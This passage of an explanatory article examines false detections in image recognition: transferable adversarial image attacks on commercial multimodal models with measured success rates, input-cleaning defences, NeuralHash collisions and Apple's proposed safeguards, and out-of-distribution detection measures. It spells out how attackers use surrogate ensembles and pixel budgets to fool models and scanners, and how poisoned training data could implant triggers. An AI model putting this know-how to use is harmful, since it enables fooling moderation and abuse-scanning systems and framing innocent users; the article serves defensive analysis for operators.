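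The attack fails if the changes depend on peculiarities of the surrogates. Jia and colleagues therefore used five together: three versions of CLIP, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. At each of 300 steps, the software also made five copies of the image, with random colour shifts and brightness from a quarter to four times the original, and averaged their gradients. A change that works on only one surrogate, or at only one brightness, mostly disappears from this average.

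These measures make a large difference. In a test on six commercial models with 100 pairs of images, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 67.5% without the variations in brightness and colour, and to 69.2% without the comparison of details. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of using several surrogates. With three versions of CLIP, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of attempts against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With one version, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

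The attack needs hardware but not much time. Yuan and colleagues made 1,000 images in three hours on four data-centre graphics processors, or about 43 seconds of processor time per image. The attacked service receives only one upload, so it can't detect the attack by looking for a series of similar queries.

### Tests on commercial models in August 2026

Jia and colleagues took 1,000 source photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples and paired each with a random photograph of an everyday scene as the target. They could change each colour value in the source by at most 16 of 255 levels. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered source and the target in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o, an older model, rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if the rating was at least 0.5.

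The table shows the results for five recent models, together with those of MPCAttack, the earlier method that had the best average.

| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

A model's resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. MPCAttack succeeded less than half as often on the GPT-5.6 models as on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new method roughly doubled the success rate on the GPT-5.6 models, but raised it by only 7 percentage points on Claude and 10 on Gemini.

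Newer models were slightly less vulnerable in some cases. The attack succeeded on 69.6% of attempts against GPT-5.5 and 82.2% against Claude Opus 4.8, but less often against their successors in the table. However, it succeeded slightly more often against Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

Letting a model reason before it answers does not seem to help against the attack. Yuan and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning, and the success rates differed by less than three points. They suggest that the attack changes what the encoder passes on, so the model's reasoning starts from wrong information about the image.

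The rates are per attempt, and an attacker can make several. If the outcomes were independent, someone who prepared three different pictures for GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. They may not be independent, since some targets are probably harder to imitate than others. But an attacker can also choose the pictures, whereas the researchers paired them at random.

### Is a similarity of 0.5 enough?

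The success rate depends heavily on how similar the two descriptions have to be. Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of judge and published results for their own attack at four thresholds:

| Similarity above | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 (usual) | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

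Whether the last row means that the attack hardly works depends on what the attacker wants. The judge's instructions reserve 1.0 for descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning, and give 0.5 to 0.7 for the "same subject" with a different perspective or missing details. Suppose the target shows a brown dog asleep on a sofa, and the model describes the altered photograph of skiers as "a dog lying in the snow". The judge should rate this around 0.6. The attack would then fail at a threshold of 0.9, even though the model reported a dog that is not there.

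The 0.5 threshold is therefore better suited to false detections, as long as the judge follows its instructions. An attacker who needed the model to repeat a whole scene in detail would succeed much less often.

A low threshold could also count descriptions that are similar by chance. This seems to have been rare in the study by Jia and colleagues, where two older attacks that barely work succeeded only 0.1% and 0.6% of the time on six commercial models. These rates would have been higher if the judge often gave 0.5 to unrelated descriptions. But in the study by Yuan and colleagues, four weak attacks that succeeded on at most 2% of attempts against every other model reached 9% to 16% against the open model Gemma 3 27B. Something other than the attacks must have made those descriptions similar. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore include unaltered source images, to measure how often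 the judge counts a success without an attack.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a check that relies less on the judge. GPT-4o picked up to three nouns for the main subjects in the target's description, and software looked for these nouns, or synonyms, in the description of the altered image. At least one appeared in 73% of cases for GPT-5.4, 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures overstate false detections, because a word such as "man" may also fit the source image. Most of the nouns appeared in 52%, 76% and 64% of cases respectively, which is closer to the success rates at a threshold of 0.5.

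Jia and colleagues count a rating of exactly 0.5 as a success, while Yuan and colleagues require more than 0.5. This could matter if the judge often gives exactly 0.5. But both groups tested an older attack, M-Attack-V2, and got almost the same success rates, 38.3% and 37.9% on GPT-5.4, and 63.0% and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their surrogates and prompts also differed, so the agreement could partly be luck, but it suggests that the measure is fairly stable.

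A larger uncertainty is how well the results apply to an operator's own task. Both groups asked the model to describe the picture and chose the targets at random from everyday scenes. A platform that screens uploads for weapons would instead ask whether the picture shows a gun, and neither study measured how often an attacker can get a "yes" to that kind of question. The attack may work better there, because the model only has to find some sign of a gun, or worse, because the question directs it to look for one thing.

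### Small source images and visible changes

All the source images in both studies were 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of the CLIP models that served as surrogates. Phone photographs are much larger. An attacker who uploads files can still use small images, because most services accept them. But the results may not apply to large photographs, for two reasons.

A large photograph gives the model more evidence of what it shows, and an attacker's changes have to outweigh that evidence. A skier who is 20 pixels tall in a small version of a photograph may be 300 pixels tall in the original, with a visible face and ski poles. When a service shrinks a large photograph, it also combines neighbouring pixels, so fine changes partly cancel out. An attacker can avoid this by calculating the changes at the smaller size and enlarging them, but the blotches may be easier to see.

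The changes may be visible even in the small images. Jia and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30.9 decibels between the original and altered versions of three examples. That is a typical change of about 7 levels per pixel value, which can show up as faint noise on a smooth background such as a clear sky. Neither study reports whether people noticed the changes.

With smaller changes the attack quickly becomes weaker. Yuan and colleagues tried four budgets on three commercial models, with 100 pairs of images:

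| Largest change per pixel value | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 255 levels | 4.0% |
| 8 | 28.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% |
| 32 | 80.0% |

The budget of 16 levels is a research convention that attackers do not have to follow. If no person looks at the uploads, as on a platform that screens millions of them automatically, nobody will notice a change of 32 levels. Even a convincing attack gains little when a reviewer checks every reported image, because the reviewer will see skiers and not a dog.

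### Cleaning the image before recognition

An operator can process every image before the model receives it, in the hope of removing an attacker's changes while keeping the objects. This is often called input cleaning or purification. Jia and colleagues tested six methods:

- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail that people hardly notice. They used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels instead of 256.
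- **Total-variation minimisation** looks for a smoother image that is still close to the original.
- **Median filtering** replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the 3 × 3 block around it.
- **ComDefend** is a neural network that compresses the image and reconstructs it.
- **DISCO** is a neural network trained to restore a clean image from an altered one.

Cleaning an image works best against fine changes and does little against broad ones. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of the block around it. If a block contains the values 98, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and, in the centre, a pixel that the attacker has raised from 100 to 116, the middle value is 100 and the filter removes the change. If the attacker has instead raised all nine original values by 16, the middle value is also 16 higher, so the filter removes none of the change.

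The next table shows the average success rates on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 pairs of images for each.

| Cleaning | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filtering | 38.2% | 60.5% |
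| DISCO | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression, which many uploads go through anyway, stopped only about one in 16 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even DISCO stopped less than a third. The median filter did almost as well, and the 1.8-point difference is too small to be meaningful with 100 pairs. An operator who wants to try cleaning images can start with the median filter, which is simple and needs no training.

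These 100 pairs were easier for the attacker than average. On the full set of 1,000, the same attack on the same six models succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the 100 pairs. The difference probably comes from the pairs themselves, because the success rates for MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 were also about 10 points higher on them. Another possible reason is that Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings using 100 pairs, which could have inflated the result of the smaller test. If DISCO prevented the same share of successes on the full set, about half of the attempts would still succeed.

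Yuan and colleagues got different results with their own attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. After JPEG compression at the same quality setting, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 60% without cleaning. Cropping the edges of the image and enlarging the rest raised the rate to 68%. But a light blur, which mixes each pixel value with those next to it, lowered the rate to 18%, and to 3% on GPT-5.4. This is a much larger effect than Jia and colleagues found for any method. Nobody has tested the same blur on both attacks, so it is unclear whether blurring is better than the other methods or whether Yuan and colleagues' attack depends more on fine detail.

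Neither study reports what cleaning did to the descriptions of unaltered images. Blurring a 224-pixel image can erase a small or distant object, so cleaning may also cause more missed detections. The success rate also leaves out some of the harm because it counts only descriptions that match the target. If a model called the skiers "a blurry crowd of birds" after cleaning, the defence would count as successful.

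An attacker who knows which cleaning method an operator uses can include it in the calculation, as Jia and colleagues did with changes in brightness. Their attack did not include any of the six cleaning methods, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher success rates against cleaning than theirs did.

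## How does an accident differ from a deliberate attack?

A false detection is an attack if someone chose the image to cause it, and an accident otherwise. The same picture can therefore be either, depending on why the sender chose it. When a service reports a dog in a photograph of skiers, for example, its operator cannot tell from the image and the wrong label alone whether the error was deliberate.

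ImageNet-A is a test collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that researchers picked because classifiers get them wrong, according to Gizmodo. Many came from iNaturalist, a site where people post animals they have seen. Someone who posted a butterfly there was trying to show it to other people, not to fool a classifier.

### Four cases

An image can be altered or unaltered, and its sender may or may not want the false label:

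| | Sent innocently | Sent to get the false label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | A shop uploads a photograph of bath bombs, and the service reports a bathtub | Someone who knows about this error uploads the same photograph |
| Altered image | A user blurs a friend's face for privacy, and the service takes the picture for a different one | LabSix changes a photograph of skiers until Google's service reports a dog |

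Some evidence supports the blurring example. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied software that reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and treats pictures with the same hash as copies. Among 202,599 celebrity portraits, they found 12 cases in which different pictures shared a hash. When they blurred all the portraits heavily, the number rose to 270, although they had not tried to make any two pictures match.

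An operator can sometimes tell whether an image was altered, for example by finding the original online. But the file does not show what the sender intended, and the sender may not be the person who altered it. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how a government could alter political pictures so that a scanning system mistakes them for illegal material, then spread them on social media. The system would report people who saved the pictures without knowing they had been altered.

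### Random tries and guided search

Suppose one random image in a million triggers a certain false label. Someone who submits $n$ independent random images gets the label at least once with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

For a million images, this is about 63%. Even then, the person only has a picture that happens to fail, which is of little use to an attacker who wants the service to mislabel a particular one.

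A guided search needs far fewer. LabSix's query attack took about 20,000 tries, with both the photograph and the false label chosen in advance.

An attacker can also resubmit an image that has fooled the service. If the service receives a million images a day, it reports this label by accident about once a day. If an attacker submits one successful image 1,000 times that day, the false-positive rate rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, although the model has not changed. The accident rate describes images that people send for other reasons, so it is a poor estimate of how many errors someone can cause deliberately.

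### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to search photographs that customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child sexual abuse material. The plan used NeuralHash, a function that compares photographs with a list of known images instead of recognising types of object. A false match is still a false detection, because the system reports a listed image that is not there.

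NeuralHash resizes a photograph to 360 × 360 pixels, and a neural network turns it into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. The software then calculates 96 weighted sums of these numbers and keeps only their signs:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b_i \cdot z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b_i$ contains the fixed weights for bit $i$, and the 96 bits together form the hash. The network should give similar vectors to a photograph and a resized or compressed copy of it, so the two often get the same hash.

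Apple (2021) measured the rate of accidental matches by comparing 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with the real list. Three matched, and none did in a separate test with about 500,000 images of adult pornography. Apple did not publish the length of the list, and Open Privacy objected that nothing was known about the 100 million photographs.

On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash, extracted from iPhone software. Within hours, someone claimed to have produced a collision (two different images with the same hash), according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Apple had reason to expect this, because *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) had already described deliberate collisions in other image hashing functions.

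The next day, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported a search for natural collisions in ImageNet, a collection that developers use to train classifiers. Among its 1.43 million images, the search found 8,272 exact duplicates and 595 other matches. Nearly all of the 595 were correct, such as copies with a different watermark. Only two pairs showed different things. A nail matched a ski, and a hatchet matched a nematode (a kind of worm), all on plain backgrounds.

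Roboflow gives the rate of accidental matches as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but the 2 trillion counts each pair twice, so the rate is about one in 500 billion. At that rate, about one random photograph in 25 million would match something on a list of 20,580 images. Apple's rate, for a list of unknown length, was one in 33 million.

Struppek and colleagues used a list of that length, made from pictures of dogs, to test deliberate collisions. To change a bit of the hash, an attacker has to move one of the 96 sums past zero. At each step, the researchers' software used gradients to push the sums with the wrong sign towards zero, with a penalty for visible changes. It succeeded for 90.8% of 10,000 photographs, after an average of 1,190 steps. Finding one match by trying random photographs would have taken about 20,000 times as many attempts.

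This comparison is rough because the accident rate is based on only two pairs. The test also made the attack easier by targeting whichever listed hash was already closest to each photograph's hash. An attacker who knew only one listed hash would have to change the photograph's hash more. Some of the altered pictures had obvious patches of colour.

| Test | Images | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, ordinary photographs against the real list | 100 million | 3 |
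| Roboflow, ImageNet pictures against each other | 1.43 million | 2 pairs |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, non-human pictures against each other | 202,599 | 0 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, portraits against each other | 202,599 | 12 |
| Struppek and colleagues, pictures altered to match a list of dogs | 10,000 | 9,081 |

The rate of accidental collisions depends heavily on the kind of picture. The portraits produced twelve collisions, or about one in 1.7 billion pairs, which is 300 times the ImageNet rate. At that rate, a new portrait checked against a list of only 1,700 portraits would have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Most people's photographs are less alike than cropped pictures of celebrities facing the camera, which may be why Apple found so few matches.

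Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate that, in a set of 100 million portraits, 5.5% would share a hash with another. This figure comes from comparing every portrait with every other, whereas Apple planned to compare each photograph only with its list, so it is not a prediction of how many customers Apple would have wrongly reported.

### The safeguards Apple proposed

Apple planned to report a customer only if their account had about 30 matches. It assumed that one photograph in a million would match by accident, about 33 times the rate it had measured. At that rate, a customer would need nearly 6 million photographs for the chance of 30 accidental matches to reach one in a trillion.

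This calculation assumes that matches are independent. Security researcher Eric Rescorla, in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, called that assumption fairly reasonable for accidents but said it "doesn't work at all" against an attacker who knows a listed hash. Such an attacker can reach the threshold by making 30 matching pictures. At 1,190 steps each, this takes about 36,000 steps, plus up to 10,000 for each picture that fails. The threshold makes an accident almost impossible, but it makes an attack only about 30 times as much work.

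Apple had three more safeguards:

- It encrypted the list, so that attackers could not read the hashes from a phone. But anyone who had one of the listed images could calculate its hash with the extracted function.
- After 30 matches, a server would compare low-resolution copies of the pictures with the list again, using a second hash function. Apple chose this function specifically to reject pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash.
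- Employees would look at the copies that passed, and report the account only if the pictures really were abuse material.

Apple's second function was there to stop exactly this attack, so Bruce Schneier was too harsh when he wrote in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple had never seemed to consider how attackers would treat the system as a whole. But for this defence to work, Rescorla explained, the second function had to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could make pictures that matched under both functions. It also had to rely on different features from the first, because otherwise pictures that fooled one would often fool the other. Nobody outside Apple could check whether the features differed.

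Apple responded to the collisions by saying that Ygvar had extracted a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Researcher Nicholas Weaver thought that attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with useless pictures. He was probably right that attacks would not lead to false reports to the police, because a reviewer would have seen that the pictures were harmless. But if 1,000 people each received 30 altered pictures that also got past the second function, the reviewers would have had 30,000 private pictures to look at.

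Apple later withdrew the plan after criticism of its effects on privacy and security, so nobody knows how well these safeguards would have worked. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Apple has reproduced all their results.

### Evidence of intent

An operator who finds a false detection can look for signs that someone caused it on purpose. Each sign also has innocent explanations, and a careful attacker can avoid leaving most of these signs.

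A series of nearly identical submissions is the clearest sign of a query attack. *Blacklight* (2020) proposes a way to detect such attacks, based on the attacker's need to send many very similar images. But a fixed camera also sends nearly identical images, and so does a customer who photographs the same shoe twenty times. The order of the submissions can help distinguish an attack from these cases. In a guided search for a label, the label's score tends to rise over hundreds of versions, which is unlikely to happen with twenty photographs of a shoe. The absence of a series does not rule out an attack, because a transfer attack needs only one upload. Server logs also do not show the calculation of NeuralHash collisions, which attackers can do on their own computers.

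An account's history can help distinguish an accident from an attack. A false detection among years of holiday photographs is probably an accident. If a week-old account has sent only images that cause false detections, someone may be testing the service. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and the history only shows who uploaded an image, not who made it. If many unconnected accounts upload the same altered file, most of their owners probably got it from somewhere else.

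*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tries to recover more of this history by linking related queries in a graph, instead of comparing each new image only with similar earlier ones. It reports that attackers who know about simple similarity checks can evade them. The graph could show that queries belong to one search, which is a step towards attributing an attack. It would not show who ran the search or why, and a security researcher testing the service would produce the same graph as a criminal.

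Another test is to crop or rotate the image slightly, or photograph it from a screen, and see whether the false label remains. Fine changes calculated for one exact image may stop working. However, small edits can also change correct results. When Struppek and colleagues rotated ordinary photographs by one degree, more than 5% of the NeuralHash bits changed on average, and a single changed bit is enough to lose an exact match. An operator should therefore run the same test on some correct detections for comparison. A label that remains does not rule out an attack, because an attacker can design the changes to tolerate rotation, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

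Even a good test gives weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare. Suppose a service makes 1,000 false reports a day, one of which comes from an attack, and that a small crop removes the false label from 80% of attack images and 20% of accidental ones. On an average day, the crop removes 0.8 labels caused by attacks and about 200 caused by accidents, so more than 99% of the images that lose their false label are accidents.

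The operator can also collect similar pictures from people who had no reason to attack the service. If other photographs of bath bombs also get the label "bathtub", the model has learned a false association, so the error could occur without anyone altering the image. The operator still doesn't know why the sender chose it. If none of the similar pictures fail, the error depends on details of this particular image, which makes an alteration more likely. However, the unaltered image of a nail that matched a ski was also an isolated case.

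An image's date can sometimes show whether it was altered to fool a particular model. Roboflow asked people who reported natural NeuralHash collisions to show, if possible, that the pictures predated the network's leak. Someone without access to a model can hardly have altered a picture to fool it. But a person could still find an old picture and submit it because it fools the model, so even a reliable date cannot rule out an attack.

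### What to do about each

Accidental false detections call for better training data. If a model labels empty hillsides "sheep", for example, its developers can add photos of empty hillsides to the training data as hard negatives. Limiting how many images each customer may send would not help, because the model would still mislabel the next empty hillside.

Retraining is less reliable against attackers, who can search for new errors in the retrained model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their digit classifier. It is more useful to limit access, for example by capping queries per account or banning accounts that are clearly running a search. These limits make a guided search slower and more expensive, but do little against transfer attacks.

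In both cases, the operator should correct the output, and doesn't need to know the sender's intent to do so. The photograph of the skiers does not show a dog, whoever sent it, so the service should withdraw the label and undo anything it did as a result. Under Apple's plan, reviewers who found the matching pictures harmless would leave the account alone and refer the case to engineers, whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

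The remaining decisions depend on which mistake would do more harm. Banning a customer should require strong evidence, such as hundreds of versions of one image with a steadily rising score, because a ban for an accident punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Mistaking an attack for an accident is usually less serious, but it is risky if the operator automatically adds every reported error to the training data, because an attacker could then choose some of the training images and use them to implant a trigger.

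## Can a service recognise images it was not trained for?

A food classifier should not label a selfie, whether the user uploaded it by mistake or on purpose. The service could decline to answer if it detected that the image was unlike its training data. Researchers have proposed many measures for this, each of which gives an image a single score for how similar it is to the training data. The service then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to reject the image.

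Such a check cannot remove every false detection. Empty hillsides and mirrors are common in photographs, so a model may rate them as familiar and still report a sheep or a second person. The measures help mainly when an image shows something not on the model's list of labels.

### Highest score and energy

The simplest measure is the highest softmax score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed refusing an image if

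$$\max_k p_k < t$$

where $p_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $t$ is the threshold. This works better than one might expect from a function that gives high scores so easily. Their digit classifier gave high scores to random noise, but in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit scored higher about 90% of the time. For a classifier of small photographs with ten labels, a familiar photograph outscored an unfamiliar scene 95% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the measure as a baseline that is still "nontrivial to surpass".

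Its main weakness is that softmax discards the overall strength of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that keeps it:

$$L(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. This number is called the log-sum-exp, and the energy is the same number with a minus sign. The service refuses an image if its log-sum-exp is too low. Two images with two possible labels show the difference:

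| Logits | Highest softmax score | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 2 | 99.995% | 12.00005 |
| 5 and −5 | 99.995% | 5.00005 |

The softmax scores are identical because the logits differ by 10 in both rows. When one label is far ahead, the log-sum-exp is slightly above the largest logit, so it shows that the evidence in the second image is much weaker. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. A familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had top softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

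Training tends to raise the correct label's logit, so familiar images usually end up with a high log-sum-exp. This isn't guaranteed, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its log-sum-exp but not its training loss. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the measure works.

Liu and colleagues compared the energy measure with the highest softmax score on a ten-label classifier. They used six collections of unfamiliar images and set the thresholds to accept 95% of familiar ones. Using the softmax score, the classifier wrongly accepted an average of 51.0% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 33.0% using the energy measure. The improvement was smallest for photographs of textures, where the share wrongly accepted fell from 59.3% to 52.8%.

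The researchers then trained the classifier further, using a large, varied collection of web images as examples of unfamiliar images. This lowered the average share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted to 3.3%. The test images may have resembled some of those web images, so the result may not hold for every kind of upload. When Hein and colleagues used noise as the unfamiliar examples instead, their classifier's scores for unfamiliar photographs hardly changed.

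The energy measure does not fully solve the problem of high confidence far from the training data either. In the proof by Hein and colleagues, one label's lead over the others grows without limit as the pixel values increase. If that label's own logit also grows, so does the log-sum-exp, and an input very unlike the training data gets a score that indicates it is familiar.

### Distance to the training images

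The other two measures use the features from which the model calculates its logits. Images of the same kind tend to have similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of all the training images is probably unfamiliar.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures the distance to class averages. The software first averages the features of all the training images with each label. It then calculates how much each feature normally varies around these averages, and how the features vary together. For a new image $x$ with features $f(x)$, the measure is

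$$M(x) = \min_c\ (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average for label $c$ and $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, describes the normal variation. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average, and a high value means that the image is unfamiliar.

Suppose a model has two features that vary independently, and the average for "pizza" is (10, 3). Within each label, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5. An image with features (14, 3) gets $(4/2)^2 = 4$, and an image with features (10, 5) gets $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. The second image is closer to the average in plain distance, but it gets the larger value because it differs in a feature that varies little among pizzas.

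An average can misrepresent a label that covers different-looking things. If "lamp" includes both desk lamps and street lamps, its average may lie between the two groups, where there are no lamps at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this by comparing the image with individual training images. The software scales each feature vector to length 1:

$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

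Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. The software calculates the distance from the new image's $z$ to each training image's $z$ and refuses the image if the $k$-th smallest distance is above a threshold. With $k = 10$, for example, a single odd training image cannot make a strange upload look familiar, because nine others would also have to be close.

This measure requires storing the features of the training images. For a million images with 2,048 features each, they take up about 8 gigabytes. Customers of a cloud service usually receive neither features nor logits, so they can use only the first of the four measures, and only if the service returns softmax scores.

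### What does keeping 95% mean?

Developers usually choose the threshold so that the service keeps 95% of familiar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for the nearest-neighbour measure. The software calculates the distance for each image in a reference collection and sorts the results. With 10,000 images and an accepted error of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. The procedure requires no unfamiliar images, which is useful because the operator does not know what users will upload.

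Setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images is a research convention that makes methods easy to compare, but it is a poor default for a large service. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 10,000 of them unfamiliar, and uses a measure that wrongly accepts 33% of the unfamiliar ones. Each day it correctly refuses 6,700 unfamiliar images and wrongly refuses 49,500 familiar ones, so 88% of its refusals are mistakes. If refusals were independent, a customer who uploaded 20 familiar photographs would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal.

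The operator can accept 99% of familiar images instead, which reduces the wrong refusals to 9,900 a day but lets through more unfamiliar images. Refusals are also unlikely to be independent, because a customer with an old camera or an unusual product may get them constantly while most others never do.

How well the threshold works depends on the reference collection. If the collection contains only the model's training images, their distances may be smaller than those of new images of familiar kinds, in which case the service will refuse more than 5% of the new images. The share can also rise later, for instance when customers start uploading pictures from a new type of camera.

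### Familiar and unfamiliar boxes

A single score for the whole image is not enough when a familiar street contains one unfamiliar object. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector trained on driving scenes that labels a moose, with high confidence, as one of its training classes. The software therefore has to assess each box separately, using that box's logits or features.

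Du and colleagues also created the standard test for this task. It uses one detector trained on 20 kinds of everyday objects (the PASCAL-VOC collection) and another trained on driving scenes (BDD100K). Both detectors then process images from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, that supposedly contain none of the objects they were trained to detect. Any box a detector draws in these images counts as a detection of an unknown object, and the measure should reject it.

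In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared all four measures on this test with their own, PLUM. The table shows the share of boxes in the MS-COCO images that each measure wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of the familiar boxes.

| Measure | Everyday objects | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 72% | 81% |
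| Energy | 57% | 60% |
| Distance to class averages | 97% | 57% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 60% | 43% |
| PLUM | 44% | 24% |

Keeping 95% of all boxes at random would mean accepting 95% of the false ones, so using the distance to class averages was worse than chance for the first detector. Even PLUM accepted almost half of that detector's false boxes.

PLUM also measures the distance to class averages, but with two changes. First, it uses features from an earlier layer, because the detector's last layers have learned to distinguish only its own labels and may discard information that does not help with that. For example, a detector trained to tell horses from cows may discard a zebra's stripes.

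The second change concerns the size of the box. Suppose there are equally many small and large boxes, and the distances of familiar objects average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the distances of unknown objects average 2 more at each box size, with the same spread. A single threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar objects is then about 11.3. It rejects 10% of the familiar objects in small boxes and none of those in large boxes. It also accepts practically every unknown object in a large box, because their distances are only around 2.

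PLUM therefore ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size, and separates boxes that touch the edge of the image from those that don't:

$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference boxes at least as far away}}{n + 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference boxes in the group. PLUM first corrects the distances for remaining differences in size within the group, and it rejects the box if $u$ is below 0.05. A giraffe the detector had labelled "horse" with a score of 0.96 got a $u$ of 0.002, while a real horse got 0.92. If the group had 999 reference boxes, 0.002 would mean that only one of them was at least as far away as the giraffe.

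For everyday objects, a single threshold on the same distances wrongly rejected between 0.05% and 20.1% of familiar boxes, depending on the group. For driving scenes, the range was 0% to 36.6%. With PLUM, the ranges were 0.8% to 7.5% for everyday objects and 2.6% to 5.8% for driving scenes. An operator who uses a single threshold and checks only the overall 5% rejection rate could therefore miss that the service is discarding a third of the correct boxes in one group, such as traffic signs cut off by the edge of the picture.

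### Near, far and farther objects

The standard test has flaws that affect all these results. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that its images include people, parts of people and dining tables, all of which the first detector was trained to recognise. Du and colleagues had checked the images by hand to exclude known objects. Some of the objects that remained had no label in the original collection, which, for example, listed the spoons and glasses but not the table under them.

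Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes in the test images and 100 of them correctly mark a person. A perfect measure would accept those 100 boxes, but the test would count them as errors, giving an error rate of 10%. A worse measure could score better by rejecting them, for example because it responds to the photographic style of the collection. Lee and colleagues found signs of such a response in PLUM. They tested it on pairs of boxes containing no object, one from a familiar image and one from OpenImages. PLUM should have ranked the box from the familiar image higher in half of the pairs, but did so in 73.5%.

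Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known objects, added new ones, and sorted the unknown objects by how much they resemble the known ones:

- **Near** objects look like something on the detector's list. Examples are a zebra or a fox for a detector that knows horses and dogs, and a laptop for one that knows televisions.
- **Far** objects have no close counterpart among the 20 everyday kinds.
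- **Farther** objects are those in everyday pictures given to the detector trained on driving scenes, whose training images differ even more from the test images.

They also counted what happened to each unknown object, which the standard test does not do. The detectors most often mistook near objects for known ones, and ignored objects more often the farther away they were. Using measures based on logits, the software found and correctly flagged about 14% of near objects but only 3% of farther ones. Measures based on features reached about 9% for the farther objects. In the original test, one detector drew no box in 59% of the images from one collection, so its published results came from the remaining 41%.

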